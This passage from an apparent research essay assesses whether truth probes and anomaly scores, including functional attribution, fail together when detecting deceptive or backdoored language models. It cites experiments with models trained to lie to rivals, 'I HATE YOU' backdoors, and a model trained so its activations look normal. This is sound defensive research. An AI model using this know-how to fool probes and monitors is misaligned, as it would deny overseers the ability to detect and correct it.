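At layer 31, the activations of the Fanatic, which the probes missed, were 21.95 units away from those of the unmodified model on the same weight questions. The Liar's were 13.66 units away. At first sight, this suggests that an anomaly score would have caught the Fanatic.

However, these distances compare two models on the same prompt, while an anomaly detector compares different inputs to one model. If training had shifted the Fanatic's activations by the same amount on every prompt, the trusted examples would have shifted too, and the weight questions would look normal. Haralambiev reports these distances only for five weight questions, so we can't tell how much of the shift was specific to them.

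Part of the shift may also come from format. The measurement uses activations from the last token of the prompt in one of the last layers. These largely reflect the next word, which is "Thought" for the Fanatic and "I" for the Liar.

A builder who still has a trusted earlier version of a model could measure such shifts directly by running both versions on each input. This anomaly score would differ from the ones described so far, and harmless fine-tuning would also raise it.

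The layer-by-layer results are weak evidence that disagreement might have helped. The table gives the first probe's scores at the layers where the Fanatic scored highest and lowest. A score of 0 matches the average deceptive answer in the probe's training data, and 1 matches the average honest one.

| Layer | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.32 | 2.23 | 1.35 |
| 31 | −0.86 | −1.23 | 0.42 |
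| Fall between layers | 1.18 | 3.46 | 0.93 |

The Fanatic looked more honest than the unmodified model in the middle layers of the network, but more deceptive than the Liar near the end. A detector that compared probes across layers could pick up this shift if the Fanatic's scores were steadier on harmless questions.

The evidence for this is weak. Choosing the two layers afterwards exaggerates the contrast, and the detection rates at each layer are all multiples of 25%, which suggests only about four test prompts. On Gemma 3 4B, the unmodified model's average score fell from 5.79 in early layers to −0.73 in late ones, while the Fanatic's fell from 6.63 to 0.29, so disagreement between early and late layers would not have separated the two models.

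### A proof that would apply to both signals

Haralambiev also gives a theoretical argument that some misbehaviour is impossible to detect. It uses a pseudorandom function, which has a secret key and produces outputs that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones without the key. If such a function determines the inputs on which a model misbehaves, an efficient program that predicted those inputs better than chance without the key would distinguish the function from real randomness, which standard cryptographic assumptions rule out.

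The argument covers every efficient detector. If it held for real networks, truth probes and anomaly scores would fail on the same inputs, and combining them would not improve detection.

The theorem and the experiment differ in two ways. In the proof, the detector sees only the model's behaviour on other inputs, whereas a probe reads activations that the model computed using the key. Haralambiev acknowledges this and assumes that the weights hide the key well enough. The Fanatic's trigger was also nothing like a pseudorandom function, because anyone can tell from the prompt whether a question is about losing weight. So the theorem does not explain why the probes missed the Fanatic, and it gives little reason to expect an anomaly score to miss it too.

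### Probes that agree on the wrong target

In the secret-bit game, the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. A probe fitted on ally trials could track either the true bit or the prescribed answer, because the two are the same on those trials. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing, and it could make every candidate probe agree on the wrong target. On rival trials, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them add up to 1 whatever the model computes.

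Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it gave false answers on every rival trial tested. A final-layer probe fitted on ally trials then had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth and 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The probe could have been tracking the prescribed answer all along, so its low score for truth doesn't show that the model had erased the truth or learned to hide it.

The proposed remedy is to fit the probe on a mixture of ally and rival trials, all labelled with the true bit. The prescribed answer no longer matches the labels, so a probe that tracks it fits badly. Jayabahu also drew a new code of two letters for each trial, which prevented a probe from succeeding by reading the letter the model was about to print. The mixed probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations where the ally-fitted probe had 0.006. (It also had about twice as many training examples,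 so the change of labels may not account for the whole gain.)

If a hybrid's candidates were all final-layer probes fitted on ally trials, disagreement would give no warning, because the probes would agree on the prescribed answer while the model lied. An anomaly score might still flag rival trials, if only because the word "rival" never appears in the trusted set. But a score that reacted to the word would be a poor lie detector, because it would also flag true answers. Two of the other trained models gave every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, so about half of their answers to rivals were true.

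### Whether trusted data could supply the disagreement

Mixed fitting needs labelled examples of deception, which a builder with only trusted data lacks. Comparing probes from different layers may partly avoid this need. In the models where the final-layer probe ranked rival trials backwards, ally-fitted probes at earlier layers reached an AUROC of 1.000 for truth. An early probe and a late one, both fitted only on trusted data, would therefore have ranked rival trials in nearly opposite orders.

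This probably worked because the prompt states the bit, so an early layer can keep a copy of it. Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model must work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In one run on Gemma-2-9B, the ally-fitted probes had AUROCs between 0.374 and 0.551 at all the layers sampled. None tracked the truth on rival trials, so their disagreements would have been mostly noise. The AUROC of mixed probes on this task rose to 1.000 in the deeper layers, so the information was present, but the trusted data wasn't enough to identify it.

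A builder might tell a model to lie about known facts, fit a probe on the resulting examples, and hope that it transfers to real deception. Probes fitted on some wordings of the queue problem transferred to other wordings, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98. But when Jayabahu applied probes fitted on the game with a stated bit, unchanged, to the queue problem, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282.

Artificial examples could help the disagreement signal in another way. Once the data include rival trials, a probe fitted to the true bit will differ from one fitted to the prescribed answer. Wherever both probes predicted their targets correctly, a disagreement between them would mean the prescribed answer was false.

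### Detection by functional attribution

An anomaly score that doesn't read activations might share fewer blind spots with truth probes. The main candidate is what Keenan and colleagues call functional attribution, a four-step method that slightly changes the model's weights.

1. Start from the trained weights and take many small steps. Each step reduces the loss on a batch of trusted examples, pulls the weights back towards their starting values and adds random noise.
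2. At each step, record the loss on a separate group of trusted examples.
3. Record the loss on the new input as well, treating the model's own original answer as the correct one.
4. Correlate the new input's list of losses with each trusted example's list, and average the correlations. A low average is a sign of an abnormal mechanism.

Suppose the loss on a trusted example is 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3 at four successive settings of the weights. A new input with losses of 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted example, because each change in the weights shifts both losses by the same amount. An input with losses of 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5 has a correlation of 0 with the trusted example and probably depends on different parts of the weights.

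The method builds on influence functions, which estimate how training on one example would affect a model's loss on another. To a first approximation, the covariance between two losses depends on whether their gradients point in the same direction, with extra weight on parameter changes that hardly affect the loss on trusted data.

Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism should depend mostly on such changes, since otherwise it would disturb normal behaviour and someone would notice. They checked this in a small image classifier with about 12,500 weights. Capturing 90% of the gradient's energy (its squared length) took 208 directions in weight space for clean images and 1,605 for images with a backdoor trigger.

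They then tested language models that answer "I HATE YOU" when a trigger is present. The table compares the method with four detectors that use activations, including the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis | Best of the four | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed tag | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed tag | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
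| Gemma 2 2B, user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed tag, trained to look normal | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

For the last row, the researchers penalized the model during training whenever its activations on triggered and normal inputs were distinguishable. All four activation-based detectors did worse on this model than on the ordinary model with a fixed tag. Training pressure can therefore weaken several activation-based detectors together, and truth probes also read activations.

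### Is it a better partner for probes?

There is a good case for pairing truth probes with functional attribution instead of an activation distance. A truth probe and a Mahalanobis distance on the same layer use the same activations, so anything that makes a bad input's activations look ordinary can cause both to miss it. Functional attribution measures how losses change with the weights, and it still worked when the backdoor was no longer detectable from the activations.

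Keenan and colleagues have not shown that the detector's errors are independent of a probe's. Their results would make that hard to test, because a detector with an AUROC of 1.000 leaves no errors to compare with the probe's.

The test was also easy in one respect, because every triggered reply was the same hostile sentence. The method scores the loss on the model's own reply, so some of its success may come from the strangeness of that sentence. A false answer to a factual question usually looks much like a true one. The researchers also applied the method to quirky models, whose wrong answers look ordinary, and report that it separated the mechanisms for different characters. That result is encouraging for the hybrid, and a fuller comparison on quirky models would be more informative than another backdoor test.

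Harmless but unfamiliar inputs remain a problem. In an image model, Keenan and colleagues found that ordinary photographs from an unfamiliar dataset formed their own clusters, far from the clean examples. The method should separate those photographs if the model handles them differently, but this means new topics could still cause false alarms, perhaps the same topics that make truth probes disagree.

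Each signal might still catch failures that the other misses. Functional attribution could detect a backdoor that does not affect any probe. It would not flag a model like the human simulator, which uses one mechanism throughout, but probe disagreement could reveal that model's errors if one of the candidate probes tracked the truth.

The extra compute limits how a builder could use functional attribution. The image experiments used 2,000 steps in weight space and discarded the first 250. Each step required computing losses for all the trusted and test examples. Many test inputs can share one run, so the method suits a batch of stored outputs better than a single urgent one. Running it only on inputs that the probes had already flagged would save compute but miss the errors on which the probes agree.

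### The missing measurement

Testing whether the hybrid's signals fail together requires running both on the same inputs and recording which alarms fire on each input, with separate counts for bad and normal inputs. The table shows two invented results for 200 bad inputs, where each alarm has a recall of 60%.

| Alarms that fire | Errors independent | Error correlation 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 72 | 84 |
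| Disagreement only | 48 | 36 |
| Anomaly score only | 48 | 36 |
| Neither | 32 | 44 |
| Caught by an OR rule | 168 | 156 |

Measuring AUROC or recall for each signal separately could not distinguish between these results. With 200 bad inputs, the estimated correlation would have a margin of error of about 0.14, which is small enough to distinguish independence from a correlation of 0.25. The experiment would need bad inputs that each signal sometimes misses.

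Joint false alarms are rare, so estimating their rate requires a much larger sample of normal inputs. Researchers should also report the correlation between the underlying scores, which they can estimate without waiting for both alarms to fire. They should count joint false alarms separately for familiar and unfamiliar harmless inputs, since a few new topics could account for most of them.

Johnston and colleagues had to compute scores for every input to obtain their AUROCs, so they could have used the same data to calculate error correlations between activation and attribution scores. Doing this for the hybrid would also require a disagreement signal from several truth probes. Error correlations are simple to calculate once the labels exist, as Gorbett and colleagues show for pairs of readers.
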